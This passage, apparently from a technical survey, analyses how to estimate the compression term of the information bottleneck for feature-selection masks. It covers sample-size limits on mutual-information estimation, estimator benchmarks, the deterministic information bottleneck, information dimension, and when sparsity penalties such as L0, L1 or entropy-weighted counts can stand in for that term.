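Suppose now that noise or rounding has made the compression term finite. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much information a finite sample can vouch for. Take any procedure that turns N independent samples of a pair (A, B) into a number L. Suppose that, for every possible distribution of the pair, L is no greater than I(A;B) with probability at least 0.99. Then, whatever distribution the samples come from, if N is at least 50,

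L ≤ 2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 0.96. The limit is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With 60,000 samples the limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits. With 751 samples it is 26 bits. By comparison, twenty independent readings, each rounded to 1,024 equally likely levels, carry 200 bits, and certifying that figure would take about 10²⁹ samples.

The proof works because a sample gives little information about rare values. McAllester and Stratos start from a distribution with a huge number of possible values and construct a second one. The second distribution keeps the probabilities of the most common values but spreads the remaining probability evenly over a set whose size is a constant times N², where N is the sample size. Its entropy is therefore at most 2 ln N plus a constant. Rare values hardly ever repeat in a sample from either distribution,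 so the two samples look alike. A procedure that must be correct for the second distribution therefore cannot return a larger value for the original.

The limit applies to procedures that make no assumptions about the distribution. Someone who knows the data are Gaussian can do much better. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, needs only a manageable number of samples.

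This limit is not a problem for relevance, even though training maximizes a lower bound on it. Relevance cannot exceed H(Y), which is far below 26 bits when Y is a COVID-19 outcome or a handwritten digit.

Compression needs an upper bound, which the theorem does not restrict. For rounded readings and a deterministic mask, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), and the cross-entropy of any model of Z is never below H(Z). McAllester and Stratos show that a sample is enough to estimate this cross-entropy. If the model's loss on a single example always lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss over N examples is within

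F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true cross-entropy. For a loss of up to 1,000 nats, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is under 7 nats.

A sample cannot show how far the cross-entropy lies above the entropy. If the best available model describes the masked input in 300 bits, the entropy could be 300 bits or 40. A better model might exploit some regularity that this one misses, and 60,000 samples cannot rule that out because they cannot certify a lower bound much above 39 bits. A selector trained to reduce the cross-entropy therefore learns to keep features that the model happens to describe in few bits, which may not be the ones that carry little information.

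If the masked input contains noise, the compression term is a difference, H(Z) − H(Z|X). The difference is still an upper bound if the second entropy is known exactly, as it is for the coin tosses of Zhmoginov and colleagues. If both entropies come from fitted models, both are overestimated, so the difference can be too high or too low. McAllester and Stratos still recommend it as an estimate without guarantees. On pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors with 106.3 nats of mutual information, it gave 104.2 nats, while the best of six methods based on lower bounds gave 62.0. They had tuned every method against the true value, which is unknown in practice. On unrelated pairs of sentences, their estimate was −2.6 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

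### How current estimators perform

An estimator without guarantees may still be accurate on real problems. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such estimators on data whose mutual information is known. KSG and WKL use the distances between neighbouring samples. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train a network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. MINDE-C and MINDE-J train diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The test data included distributions with a formula for the mutual information, reversible distortions of simple distributions, and real images paired by their content.

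One test combined up to 64 independent pairs of variables, each pair sharing 2 nats of information, and gave every estimator 100,000 samples. The table shows average estimates over ten runs, in nats. The last column uses the same correlated Gaussians as before, but with each value passed through a fixed function that makes it uniformly distributed. That function is reversible, so the true information is still 128 nats.

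| Estimator | 4 pairs (true value 8) | 16 pairs (true value 32) | 64 pairs (true value 128) | 64 pairs, made uniform (true value 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| NWJ | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| MINE | 6.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| KSG | 7.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| WKL | 8.2 | 25.0 | 60.7 | 10.1 |
| MINDE-C | 7.8 | 31.0 | 99.6 | 50.1 |
| MINDE-J | 7.8 | 31.8 | 103.1 | 30.9 |

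An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples processed at once, which is 6.24 nats for 512 samples. Estimates from the other critics and KSG also level off below 10 nats. Any of these, used as a compression penalty, would be about the same for 16 pairs as for 64. The diffusion models' estimates track the true value much further, but a change of scale alone cuts them by about half or more.

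Foresti and colleagues argue that any estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information being measured. Their example is a reading rounded to n equally likely levels. The rounded value carries log₂ n bits about the original, and seeing every level even once takes at least n samples. Measuring 10 bits therefore takes at least 1,024 samples, and measuring 40 bits takes at least about a trillion.

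Small samples can also push an estimate up. With four Gaussian pairs and a true value of 8 nats, KSG gave an estimate of 5.2 from 1,000 samples and 7.4 from 100,000. MINDE-C gave 28.9 from 1,000 samples and came down to 8.1 only at 10,000. In a study of 751 patients, KSG would probably underestimate the information, and MINDE-C would probably overestimate it several times over.

Even with plenty of samples, rounding errors limit how accurately the compression term can be measured. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats of information. When I is large, ρ is very close to 1, and a small error in ρ causes an error about e²ᴵ times as large in I. At 6.56 nats, ρ is only a millionth short of 1, which is roughly the smallest difference that single precision can represent. When a mask passes on a reading with very little noise, the correlation between the noisy copy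 and the original is this close to 1.

The same problem undermines the diffusion estimators. Foresti and colleagues derived a bound for MINDE-C in which the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and more slowly than the information. The bound holds only if the information in each dimension stays bounded and the distribution is smooth enough. The stacked pairs meet the first condition, at 2 nats each, but the compression term does not. It compares the input with a partial copy of itself, so the information in each kept dimension grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

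Raw images are harder still. Foresti and colleagues paired raw MNIST pictures of the same digit, which share 2.3 nats of information when all ten digits occur. Four of the seven estimators returned no result because they ran out of time or the calculation became unstable. MINE was off by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36. On raw colour photographs from CIFAR-10, estimation failed completely. But once a network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were never off by more than 0.03 nats.

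Reducing the data first works well for estimating relevance, where only the label matters, but it changes the quantity being measured for the compression term. By the data processing inequality, the reduced versions of X and Z share at most as much information as the originals, so even a perfect estimate of the information they share can be far below the mask's true compression term.

Discrete features avoid the infinite values, so only the sampling problem remains. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) introduces an estimator for discrete data. In tests, it stayed accurate as the numbers of dimensions and categories grew, while other neural estimators soon began to fail. Each dimension of one variable in those tests depended only on its counterpart in the other, a simpler structure than most real inputs have.

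### When estimation succeeds in high dimensions

Mutual information can sometimes be estimated accurately even when there are many features. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) started with two sets of ten variables that shared 4 bits of information, and passed each set through a random network that turned it into 500 numbers. From only 256 samples of the networks' outputs, they recovered almost exactly 4 bits.

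They attribute this success to three conditions: the dependence between the two variables runs through a small number of hidden dimensions, the critic is flexible enough to represent them, and there are enough samples to cover them. For Gaussian variables, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows roughly as K²/I, where K is the number of hidden dimensions and I is the information. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions instead of ten, the estimate recovered only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, it stayed far below 4 bits.

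Abdelaleem and colleagues also describe a way to detect failed estimates. They train the critic while tracking its estimate on held-out data, stop where that estimate peaks, and report the value on the training data at that point. They repeat this on the whole data set, on each half, on each third and so on down to each tenth, and with larger critics until the estimate stops rising. If the average estimate changes along a straight line as the number of parts grows, they extend the line back to estimate what unlimited data would give. If it curves, they report that the estimate has failed. The check can miss failures, because a critic that is too limited can produce a straight line and a wrong answer.

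Pairs of distorted MNIST images that shared only the digit had about 3.3 bits of information in common, and the procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples. On noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples when the whole network was trained from scratch, but it settled quickly at about 3 bits when the network had already been trained to recognise such photographs.

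These conditions suit the relevance term, because a label with a few possible values can share only a few bits with anything, but they suit the compression term only for some masks. A mask that keeps twenty noisy readings that all rise and fall together might qualify. Twenty unrelated readings and thirty patches of a lung scan would involve many more dimensions, and probably far more than the 10 or so bits up to which Abdelaleem and colleagues tested their methods. Their procedure also tends to underestimate information, and it never significantly overestimated it in their experiments. This helps scientists avoid false alarms when they are looking for a real dependence, but a compression penalty that is too low lets a mask keep more information than the penalty accounts for.

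The procedure also takes a lot of computation. To measure a single mask, the data is split into one part, then two, and so on up to ten, which means training 55 critics for each critic size. Training a selector changes the mask, and therefore the compression term, at every step, so the procedure is practical for checking a finished mask but not for training a selector.

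## When the number of kept features matches the information kept

The compression term is too hard to estimate at every step of training, but the features a mask keeps are easy to count. For four fair bits and a global mask, the count and the compression term were equal. To see how generally this holds, we start with discrete features, whose entropies are finite, and we separate which features a masked input shows the selector chose from what it shows their values are.

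### The choice and the values

Suppose the predictor receives both the masked input Z and the mask M. Together they carry

I(X; Z, M) = I(X;M) + I(X;Z|M)

bits about the input. Once M is known, X determines Z exactly, so the last term is simply H(Z|M). Z alone cannot carry more than Z and M together, and therefore

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;M) + H(Z|M)

I(X;M) is the choice part, the information that the choice of features carries about X, and H(Z|M) is the value part. The two sides are equal if the predictor can recover the mask from Z, for example because Z includes a marker for each dropped position. Without a marker, if some features can have a true value of zero, a zero in Z could mean either that value or a dropped feature, and the right-hand side may be too high. From here on, we assume the predictor can see the mask unless the text says otherwise.

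The count limits the value part. If no feature has more than L possible values, each kept value takes at most log₂ L bits, so

H(Z|M) ≤ average number of kept features × log₂ L

For yes-or-no tests, that is one bit per kept test.

The choice part does not add a fixed amount of information per kept feature. With the same four fair bits, a selector could read X3 and X4 as a binary number from 0 to 3 and use it to choose exactly one bit to keep. The position of the kept bit reveals both X3 and X4, which is 2 bits of information. Its value adds another bit if the selector kept X1 or X2, but nothing if it kept X3 or X4, because the position already reveals those values. On average, one kept bit carries 2.5 bits of information.

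A choice of k features out of d can carry at most log₂ (d choose k) bits, the logarithm of the number of possible choices. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses this figure for the uncertainty about which features matter to a model. Choosing one of 81 measurements can carry up to 6.3 bits, and choosing 20 of them up to 62. The values of the kept features can carry more or less information than the choice. Twenty readings rounded to 1,024 levels can carry up to 200 bits, compared with 62 for the choice. If the selector keeps five of 81 yes-or-no tests, the values carry at most 5 bits and the choice up to 24.6.

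In *ASSS*, the bottleneck variable consists of the selection indicators without the selected values, so the compression term is only the choice part of this split. The selection rate is a poor substitute for that term, because a selector that always selects everything has the highest possible rate, but its choice carries no information.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* has the opposite problem. It replaces the compression term with the divergence of the mask's distribution, given the input, from a fixed prior, and presents this as an upper bound. By the algebra behind Alemi and colleagues' bound, this penalty is an upper bound on the choice part, but it omits the value part. Suppose the input is 81 independent tests, each positive half the time, and the prior keeps each one with probability 0.5. If the mask also keeps each test by a fair coin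 toss, the penalty is zero, but the masked input carries 40.5 bits.

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, include both parts. Their method switches the features of an image representation on and off, and they bound the information that gets through by a "mask cost" plus a "feature cost". They compute the mask cost from the probability of keeping a feature given the image. If the selector keeps a feature for half of all images, with no randomness given the image, that probability is always 0 or 1 and the mask cost is zero, even though the true choice part is 1 bit. They should use the feature's keep rate over all images instead. For the feature cost, they bound each active feature by a constant based on differential entropy, but this doesn't limit the mutual information when a continuous feature passes through unaltered. Their conclusion that limiting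 the number of active features limits the information therefore needs a different argument.

### One mask for every input

A global mask has no choice part, because M never changes. Everything is in the values, and the compression term is the joint entropy of the kept features. If the features are independent, their entropies add up:

I(X;Z) = Σ H(Xᵢ), summed over the kept features

If every feature also has the same entropy H, the sum is kH. The count is then exact up to a constant factor, and the bottleneck objective becomes

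minimise −I(Z;Y) + λk, with λ = βH

For readings rounded to 1,024 equally likely levels, H is 10 bits, so β = 0.01 is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 0.1 bits of relevance per kept reading. Anyone who sets λ directly is solving the bottleneck problem for some β and doesn't need to measure the compression term.

The same conditions would make one of the two penalties used by Yang and colleagues redundant. Their objective weights the compression term by β and the number of kept features by λ, and it reduces to INVASE when β is zero. With a global mask and independent features of equal entropy H, the two penalties would combine into a single penalty of λ + βH per kept feature, and the objective would reduce to INVASE for every β. Under the fixed budget they use in training, every mask that keeps k features would then have the same compression term, so β could not affect the choice of features.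 However, their masks vary from patient to patient, and clinical measurements are rarely independent, so the compression term can still distinguish between masks with the same count.

If the entropies differ, a plain count weights the features incorrectly. A test that is positive for half of all patients carries 1 bit, and one positive for one patient in a hundred carries 0.08 bits, but the count gives both the same weight. Weighting each feature in proportion to its entropy corrects this. This is much easier than measuring the compression term as a whole, because it takes only a table of how often each value occurs, one feature at a time. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate the entropy of a yes-or-no test.

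Dependence between features is harder to correct for. When the kept features are dependent, their joint entropy is less than the sum of their individual entropies, and the difference is their total correlation. The weighted count is then an upper bound on the joint entropy, and the gap between them depends on the data.

### Masks that ignore the input

The same reasoning extends to some random masks. *Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) learns a separate drop probability for each feature and uses the same probabilities for every input. For each input, the method independently sets each feature to zero with its drop probability, then multiplies the remaining features by a common factor to keep the overall scale steady. Kim and colleagues used it to help software agents explore mazes without being distracted by noise. Their features are the outputs of a network that processes each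 frame, but the mathematics is the same for a mask on the raw input.

Their bound begins by adding up the information one entry at a time:

I(X;Z) = Σ I(Zᵢ; X | Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁)

Each coin affects only its own feature, so once Xᵢ is known, the other features reveal nothing more about Zᵢ. X can therefore be replaced by Xᵢ in each term. The earlier entries may already have revealed some of what Zᵢ would say about Xᵢ, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger:

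I(X;Z) ≤ Σ I(Zᵢ; Xᵢ)

The gap is Σ H(Zᵢ) − H(Z), the total correlation of the masked input, and it is zero if the features are independent.

What remains is a price for each feature. Let πᵢ be the probability of keeping feature i. A kept feature delivers all of its H(Xᵢ) bits and a dropped one delivers none, which gives

I(X;Z) ≤ Σ πᵢ H(Xᵢ)

Kim and colleagues present this last step as an approximation, because it treats a zero in Z as uninformative. If the mask is hidden and the feature can be zero, a zero in Z is weak evidence that the feature was zero. For example, if a yes-or-no test is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and the mask keeps it half the time, the formula gives 0.5 bits, but the true figure is 0.31 bits when the predictor cannot see the mask. The formula never underestimates the information, so it still gives the upper bound that the compression term requires.

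When all the features have the same entropy H, the bound is H times the expected number of kept features, so penalising the expected count is the same as penalising the bound. When the entropies differ, the bound weights each feature's probability of being kept by its entropy. In both cases the compression term trains only these probabilities, so the entropies can come from any estimator, including one based on bins. This avoids a problem that Amjad and Geiger described, in which a binned compression term provides no useful gradient for training.

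Suppose two features are copies of the same fair bit, and the mask keeps each half the time. The bound is 1 bit, but the true figure is 0.75, because the second copy adds nothing when both survive. Kim and colleagues expect the gap to shrink during training, since the objective penalizes keeping a redundant feature that adds little relevance. That is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't limit how large the gap can be. After training, the method can also switch to a deterministic mask that keeps every feature with a drop probability below 0.5. This mask is global, so the number of features it keeps can differ from the information it keeps only because of the dependence and unequal entropies discussed above.

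The bound holds only if the mask does not depend on the input. Take the test that is positive for one patient in a hundred, and suppose a selector keeps its result for every positive patient and an equal number of negative ones. The keep rate is 2%, so the formula gives 0.02 × 0.08, or 0.0016 bits. But half of the kept results are positive, so each one carries a full bit. The value part is therefore 0.02 bits, about twelve times what the formula gives, and the choice part adds to that. INVASE also has a keep probability for each feature, but its selector calculates these probabilities from the input, so the bound of Kim and colleagues does not justify counting its kept features in place of measuring information.

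### Deterministic masks and the cost of entropy

Many instance-wise selectors, including L2X's, are deterministic at inference time. The choice part is then H(M), and the whole compression term is H(Z).

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, proposed entropy as the cost for every encoder, including random ones. In the form used here, their objective is

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β H(Z)

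"The Deterministic Information Bottleneck" argues that mutual information measures how much is communicated through Z, while entropy measures how much is needed to represent or store Z, which is often what people want to limit. The two differ by H(Z|X), the randomness that the encoder adds. Limiting entropy penalizes this randomness, but the standard bottleneck doesn't.

To solve the problem, Strouse and Schwab subtracted a fraction α of H(Z|X) from the entropy cost and let α shrink to zero. The resulting encoder sends each input x to the single code z with the highest value of

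log p(z) − D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β

The first term favours codes already in frequent use, and the second favours codes that lead to the right prediction. Determinism thus follows from the entropy cost and needs no extra assumption. Strouse and Schwab note, however, that the limit of the solutions is not guaranteed to solve the limiting problem.

They compared the two costs on random problems with 256 inputs and 32 outcomes. Judged by mutual information, the solutions were about equally good. Judged by entropy, those of the standard bottleneck were much worse, and under strong compression they had more entropy than the input. This is because an encoder can bring I(X;Z) down to zero in two ways. It can send every input to the same code, which takes no storage, or it can pick one of 256 codes at random, which takes 8 bits. The standard algorithm consistently ended up with random codes. Starting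 it closer to a single code narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

Masks can show the same difference. The table compares four ways of masking the four fair bits, where Y is 1 only if X1 and X2 are both 1. The predictor sees the mask, and the entropy includes it.

| Mask | Average count | I(X;Z) | Entropy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep X1 and X2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.811 |
| Keep X1, and X2 only if X1 is 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.811 |
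| Toss a coin: keep X1 and X2 on heads, nothing on tails | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.406 |
| Keep the bit whose position X3 and X4 give | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.156 |

The two information costs differ only for the coin toss, where the count agrees with mutual information. The entropy cost includes 1 bit for the coin itself, so the scheme has the same cost as always keeping both bits but provides half the relevance. Under mutual information, the coin toss still beats keeping X1 alone. Domb (2026) notes more generally in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* that the best encoders under the standard cost are usually random, and that deterministic ones typically cannot reach every point on the curve. Someone who needs the same explanation every time will still prefer a deterministic mask, for which the two costs are equal.

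In the second row, the count is exact even though the mask depends on the input. This holds for any selector that reads features one at a time, keeps every feature it reads, and uses only the kept values to choose the next feature or stop. If the features are independent and have equal entropy H, each new one adds H bits, regardless of how the selector chose it. The kept values also determine each of these choices, so the mask adds no further information and the total is H times the average number of features kept.

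The selector in the fourth row breaks this rule because it bases its choice on bits it might not pass to the predictor. The selectors of L2X and INVASE can do this too, since they process the whole input before choosing, and an instance-wise mask can even reveal the answer. No general formula converts the number of features these selectors keep into an amount of information.

A fixed budget still loosely limits how much information a mask can carry. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) points out that limiting the number of different outputs a deterministic encoder can produce also limits the entropy of its output. A mask that keeps k of d yes-or-no tests has at most (d choose k) × 2ᵏ different outputs, so its entropy is at most log₂ (d choose k) + k bits. For five tests out of 81, that is 29.6 bits, while a global mask that keeps five tests carries at most 5. The budget therefore rules out very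 informative masks, but one mask can still carry several times as much information as another with the same count.

Within that range, the entropy penalty is lower when the same features are chosen for everyone, because H(M) is then zero, and when the chosen features have values that rarely vary or can be predicted from one another. None of this affects the count. Which measure is better depends on the purpose of the explanation. For example, a doctor may want a list of features that changes with the patient, but the entropy penalty is higher for such lists.

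Some methods need both an entropy penalty and a limit on features, because the two apply to different things. Costa, Papatsouma and Markos (2026), in *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm*, sort samples into groups and penalise the entropy of the group labels, while a separate L1 limit controls how many features help define the groups. On 412 bladder cancer samples with 18,193 genes each, the method selected 94 genes. Limiting the number of genes can't replace the entropy penalty, because the labels for a few groups have low entropy whether 94 genes define the groups or all 18,193 do.

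### Continuous features and the share of information lost

Entropy costs work only for discrete variables. Strouse and Schwab point out that if Z were continuous, its differential entropy could fall without limit, and the best encoder would trivially send every input to a single value. Mutual information has the opposite problem, becoming infinite as soon as a mask lets one continuous reading through. We can still give the count of kept features a meaning, but only by comparing how fast information grows as the readings become more precise.

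Round every feature to steps of 1/n. If the d features have a joint density, the entropy of the rounded input for large n is approximately

d log₂ n + h(X)

where h(X) is the joint differential entropy. The first term grows with the resolution and the second doesn't. The factor in front of log₂ n is the information dimension, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. For a vector with a joint density it is simply the number of features.

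Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Relative Information Loss in the PCA*, used this growth to define the share of information that a system loses:

relative information loss = limit of H(X̂ₙ|Z) / H(X̂ₙ) as n grows

Here X̂ₙ is the input rounded to steps of 1/n. The numerator is the uncertainty about the rounded input that remains after seeing Z, and the denominator is the uncertainty before seeing Z. For a mask that keeps k of d features, the numerator grows like (d − k) log₂ n and the denominator like d log₂ n, so the loss tends to (d − k)/d, the share of features dropped.

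Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a resolution of 8 bits per feature, the input holds 800 bits, and whichever ten features the mask keeps, they hold 80 bits, or a tenth of the total. At 16 bits, the input holds 1,600 bits and the ten features hold 160, which is still a tenth.

Geiger and Kubin proved this for a much wider class of systems, including deterministic instance-wise masks. The features must have a joint density, and the selector must divide the possible inputs into finitely many well-behaved regions and keep the same features throughout each region. The relative loss is then the average share of features dropped, with each region weighted by its probability.

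*Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2013) gives the example of a centre clipper, a circuit that suppresses faint noise in audio signals. It passes a signal on unaltered if the signal is strong enough and otherwise outputs zero, so it is in effect an instance-wise mask on a single feature. A lab report that shows a blood reading only when it is abnormal works in the same way. Geiger and Kubin show that such a system both passes on and loses an infinite amount of information, so neither amount describes it, but the relative loss does. If 95% of readings are normal, the relative loss is 0.95.

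Random masks follow the same rule. Rényi showed that a variable that is continuous with probability γ and otherwise discrete has information dimension γ. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) uses such variables to describe sparse signals, in which most entries are zero. A continuous feature that a mask keeps with probability γ and otherwise sets to zero is also a variable of this kind. Given the mask, the feature has dimension 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is not. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) shows that the dimension conditional on the mask is the average of these values, which is γ. Adding the dimensions of all the features gives the expected number kept.

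Wu and Verdú list two other ways to get the same number without rounding. One measures how many bits it takes to describe a variable as the permitted error shrinks. The other adds Gaussian noise and measures the mutual information as the noise shrinks. When the noise is already small, dividing its standard deviation by ten adds about 3.3 bits for each continuous feature, whatever the feature is. So if the resolution is fine enough, the count accounts for most of the compression term under any of these definitions.

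A sparsity penalty of λ per feature approximates β times the compression term at high resolution, provided β shrinks as the resolution increases. At resolution n, the compression term for a global mask that keeps k features is about k log₂ n plus their joint differential entropy. If β log₂ n stays equal to λ, the penalty tends to λk as n grows, because the entropy's contribution goes to zero. If β were fixed, the penalty would grow without limit. For example, a λ of 0.1 bits per feature corresponds to β = 0.0125 at 8 bits and β = 0.00625 at 16 bits.

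### What the limit leaves out

The parts that vanish in the limit, such as differences in scale, can be large at the precision of real measurements. Suppose that ten of the 100 features vary over only a sixteenth of the range of the others. Each then has 4 bits less than the rest at any resolution. When the other features have 8 bits each, these ten hold 40 of 760 bits, or 5.3% of the information. Counting features gives them a 10% share, almost twice the true figure. Their share rises to 7.7% at 16 bits and 9.4% at 64 bits, approaching 10%, but no clinical reading is accurate to 64 bits. Correlation between the features also enters only through the differential entropy, so it disappears in the limit in the same way.

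The mask's share of the information also goes to zero as the resolution of the values increases. The choice of ten features out of 100 can carry up to 44 bits at any resolution. That is more than half of the 80 bits used for the values at 8-bit resolution, but only a little over a quarter of the 160 bits used at 16-bit resolution. The theorem therefore covers instance-wise masks, but it doesn't measure how much their patterns reveal.

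Geiger and Kubin call some consequences of their measure counterintuitive. For example, replacing two continuous variables with their sum loses half the information, even if the two are so strongly correlated that the sum nearly determines both. They explain that the measure weights every bit equally, whereas people care more about some bits than others. In an 8-bit number, losing either the first or the last bit counts as a loss of one eighth. This is a serious limitation for blood readings because the last digits are mostly measurement error, and the limit adds more and more of them.

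The measure also does not account for relevance. Principal component analysis rotates the data and keeps the directions in which they vary most. By the relative measure, it loses exactly as much information as dropping the same number of features arbitrarily. Yet Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, show that it can lose no relevant information if everything relevant lies in the directions kept. Similarly, a mask that drops 61 of 81 continuous measurements loses 75% of the information in the relative sense, even if the other 20 are enough to determine the diagnosis. This is not a problem for the bottleneck objective, which has a separate term for relevance, but the share of features kept does not measure how complete an explanation is.

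Requiring a joint density rules out some common data. Height, weight and body mass index are three continuous features, but any two of them determine the third, so their information dimension is 2. Dropping one of the three loses no information, but counting features would give a loss of one third. The same problem arises with exact copies, percentages that add up to 100, and any other feature calculated from the rest. In these cases the loss still depends on information dimension, but that dimension no longer equals the number of features.

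Discrete features have an information dimension of zero. If a patient's chart combines continuous readings with yes-or-no answers, the limit counts only the readings, so a single blood value outweighs any number of answers. A sparsity penalty weights both equally, which neither the limit nor the discrete calculation supports. Digital images are also discrete, since a typical pixel has 256 brightness levels in each colour. The limit therefore applies to them only as an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how close the joint entropy of the 8-bit pixel values is to 8 bits per pixel per colour.

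### Conditions for replacing the compression term

The table gives the conditions for a hard mask whose pattern the predictor can see. A mask that "ignores the input" is either global or random with the same probabilities for every input. H is the entropy of one feature.

| Features | Mask | Status of the count | Price or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, independent, equal entropy | Ignores the input | Exact | λ = βH |
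| Discrete, independent, unequal entropies | Ignores the input | Exact if weighted by entropy | λᵢ = βH(Xᵢ) |
| Discrete, dependent | Ignores the input | Upper bound if weighted by entropy | Average total correlation of the kept features |
| Discrete, independent, equal entropy | Instance-wise, each step based only on values already kept | Exact | λ = βH |
| Discrete, any other case | Instance-wise, based on the whole input | Unsupported | Count limits the value part only; the choice can add up to log₂ (d choose k) bits for k kept features |
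| Continuous, with a joint density | Global or instance-wise | True only in the limit of fine resolution | Scale, correlation and the choice of features all drop out |
| Continuous, some calculated from others | Global or instance-wise | Unsupported | Information dimension replaces the count |
| Continuous and discrete together | Global or instance-wise | Unsupported | The limit ignores the discrete features |

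## Choosing a sparsity penalty and its strength

When a feature count replaces the compression term, we still have to choose how the count enters the loss and how much weight it gets. The options are a fixed budget, an L0 penalty, an L1 penalty, an entropy-weighted count and a divergence from a prior, and they penalize different properties of a mask. The divergence needs the most care, because with some priors the mask with the lowest penalty keeps half the features at random.

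### What makes a mask expensive

A fixed budget sets the number of kept features, k, instead of penalising each one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, used a fixed budget in LimitedInk, a text classifier that explains each prediction with a chosen share of the words. LimitedInk samples k words the same way L2X does. An extra loss term sorts the mask entries and penalises their distance from a mask with exactly k ones. Another term penalises differences between neighbouring entries, which favours whole phrases. This second term does not count the kept words, since the penalty for a run of ten words is no larger than for a single word.

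An L0 penalty adds λ for every nonzero entry of the mask. The count jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. A common one is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, use it to choose which concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, an image classifier may rely on. The selector gives each feature a score φ. Training then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

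s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + φ) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, s(b − a) + a))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a temperature. The number a lies slightly below 0 and b slightly above 1. The second line stretches s a little past both ends of its range and clips the excess, so the mask entry z is sometimes exactly 0 and sometimes exactly 1. The values in between let a gradient through. The chance that the entry is nonzero is

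P(z > 0) = σ(φ − τ log(−a/b))

which changes smoothly with φ, so training can penalise the sum of these chances. With a = −0.1, b = 1.1, τ = 2/3 and φ = 0, the entry is exactly 0 for 17% of draws and exactly 1 for another 17%. An entry of 0.01 adds as much to the count as an entry of 1.

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the mask entries to the loss. A soft mask with this penalty can be trained by ordinary gradient descent without random sampling, but the predictor can undo a uniform shrinking of the entries. A sigmoid also never reaches zero, so the user has to pick a threshold after training. Panousis and Marcos freeze the selector after training and retrain the classifier at each threshold they try, so the accuracy they report is that of the mask a reader sees. If the entries are keep probabilities and the network samples a hard mask from them, their sum is the expected number of kept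 features, so the L1 penalty on the probabilities is, in expectation, an L0 penalty on the mask.

An entropy-weighted count multiplies each feature's keep probability by that feature's entropy. It trains the same way as an L1 penalty with a fixed weight for each feature. A divergence from a prior compares each keep probability θ with a preset target rate r. This divergence has a simple formula, so only the prediction loss needs sampled masks. Some methods sample soft masks. Others use a straight-through estimator, which predicts from a hard mask but computes the gradients as if the mask were soft.

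| Penalty | Cost of a feature with keep probability θ | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | None, up to k features | The number of features |
| L0 | λθ | The number of features |
| L1 on a soft mask | λ times the entry | The size of the entries |
| Entropy-weighted count | βθH(Xᵢ) | The information in the kept values |
| Divergence from a prior | β D(θ‖r) | The distance of θ from r |

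### Where the charge for values went

Paranjape and colleagues derived the divergence by applying the variational bound on I(X;Z) to a masked document. For a single sentence x, the selector keeps x with probability θ(x) and otherwise outputs a zero. The bound compares the distribution of this output with a prior, which cannot depend on the document. The prior produces a zero with probability 1 − r and a sentence drawn from the distribution p of all sentences with probability r. Their appendix first writes the prior as if it depended on x, but the calculation that follows uses the correct version.

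Only two outcomes are possible, so the divergence has two parts. If the selector drops the sentence, the contribution is

(1 − θ(x)) log((1 − θ(x)) / (1 − r))

If the selector keeps the sentence, the contribution is

θ(x) log(θ(x) / (r p(x)))

The factor p(x) appears because the prior would have to produce this very sentence, and not just any sentence. Taking it out of the logarithm and adding the two parts gives

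D(θ(x)‖r) − θ(x) log p(x)

The first term, the mask divergence, compares a coin that lands heads with probability θ(x) to one that lands heads with probability r. It depends only on the mask. The second term, −θ(x) log p(x), is the keep probability times the length of the best code for the sentence, −log p(x). If the keep probability is the same for every input, the second term averages to θH(X), which is the entropy-weighted count. When the compression term is split into choice and values, the first term is the choice part and the second is the values part.

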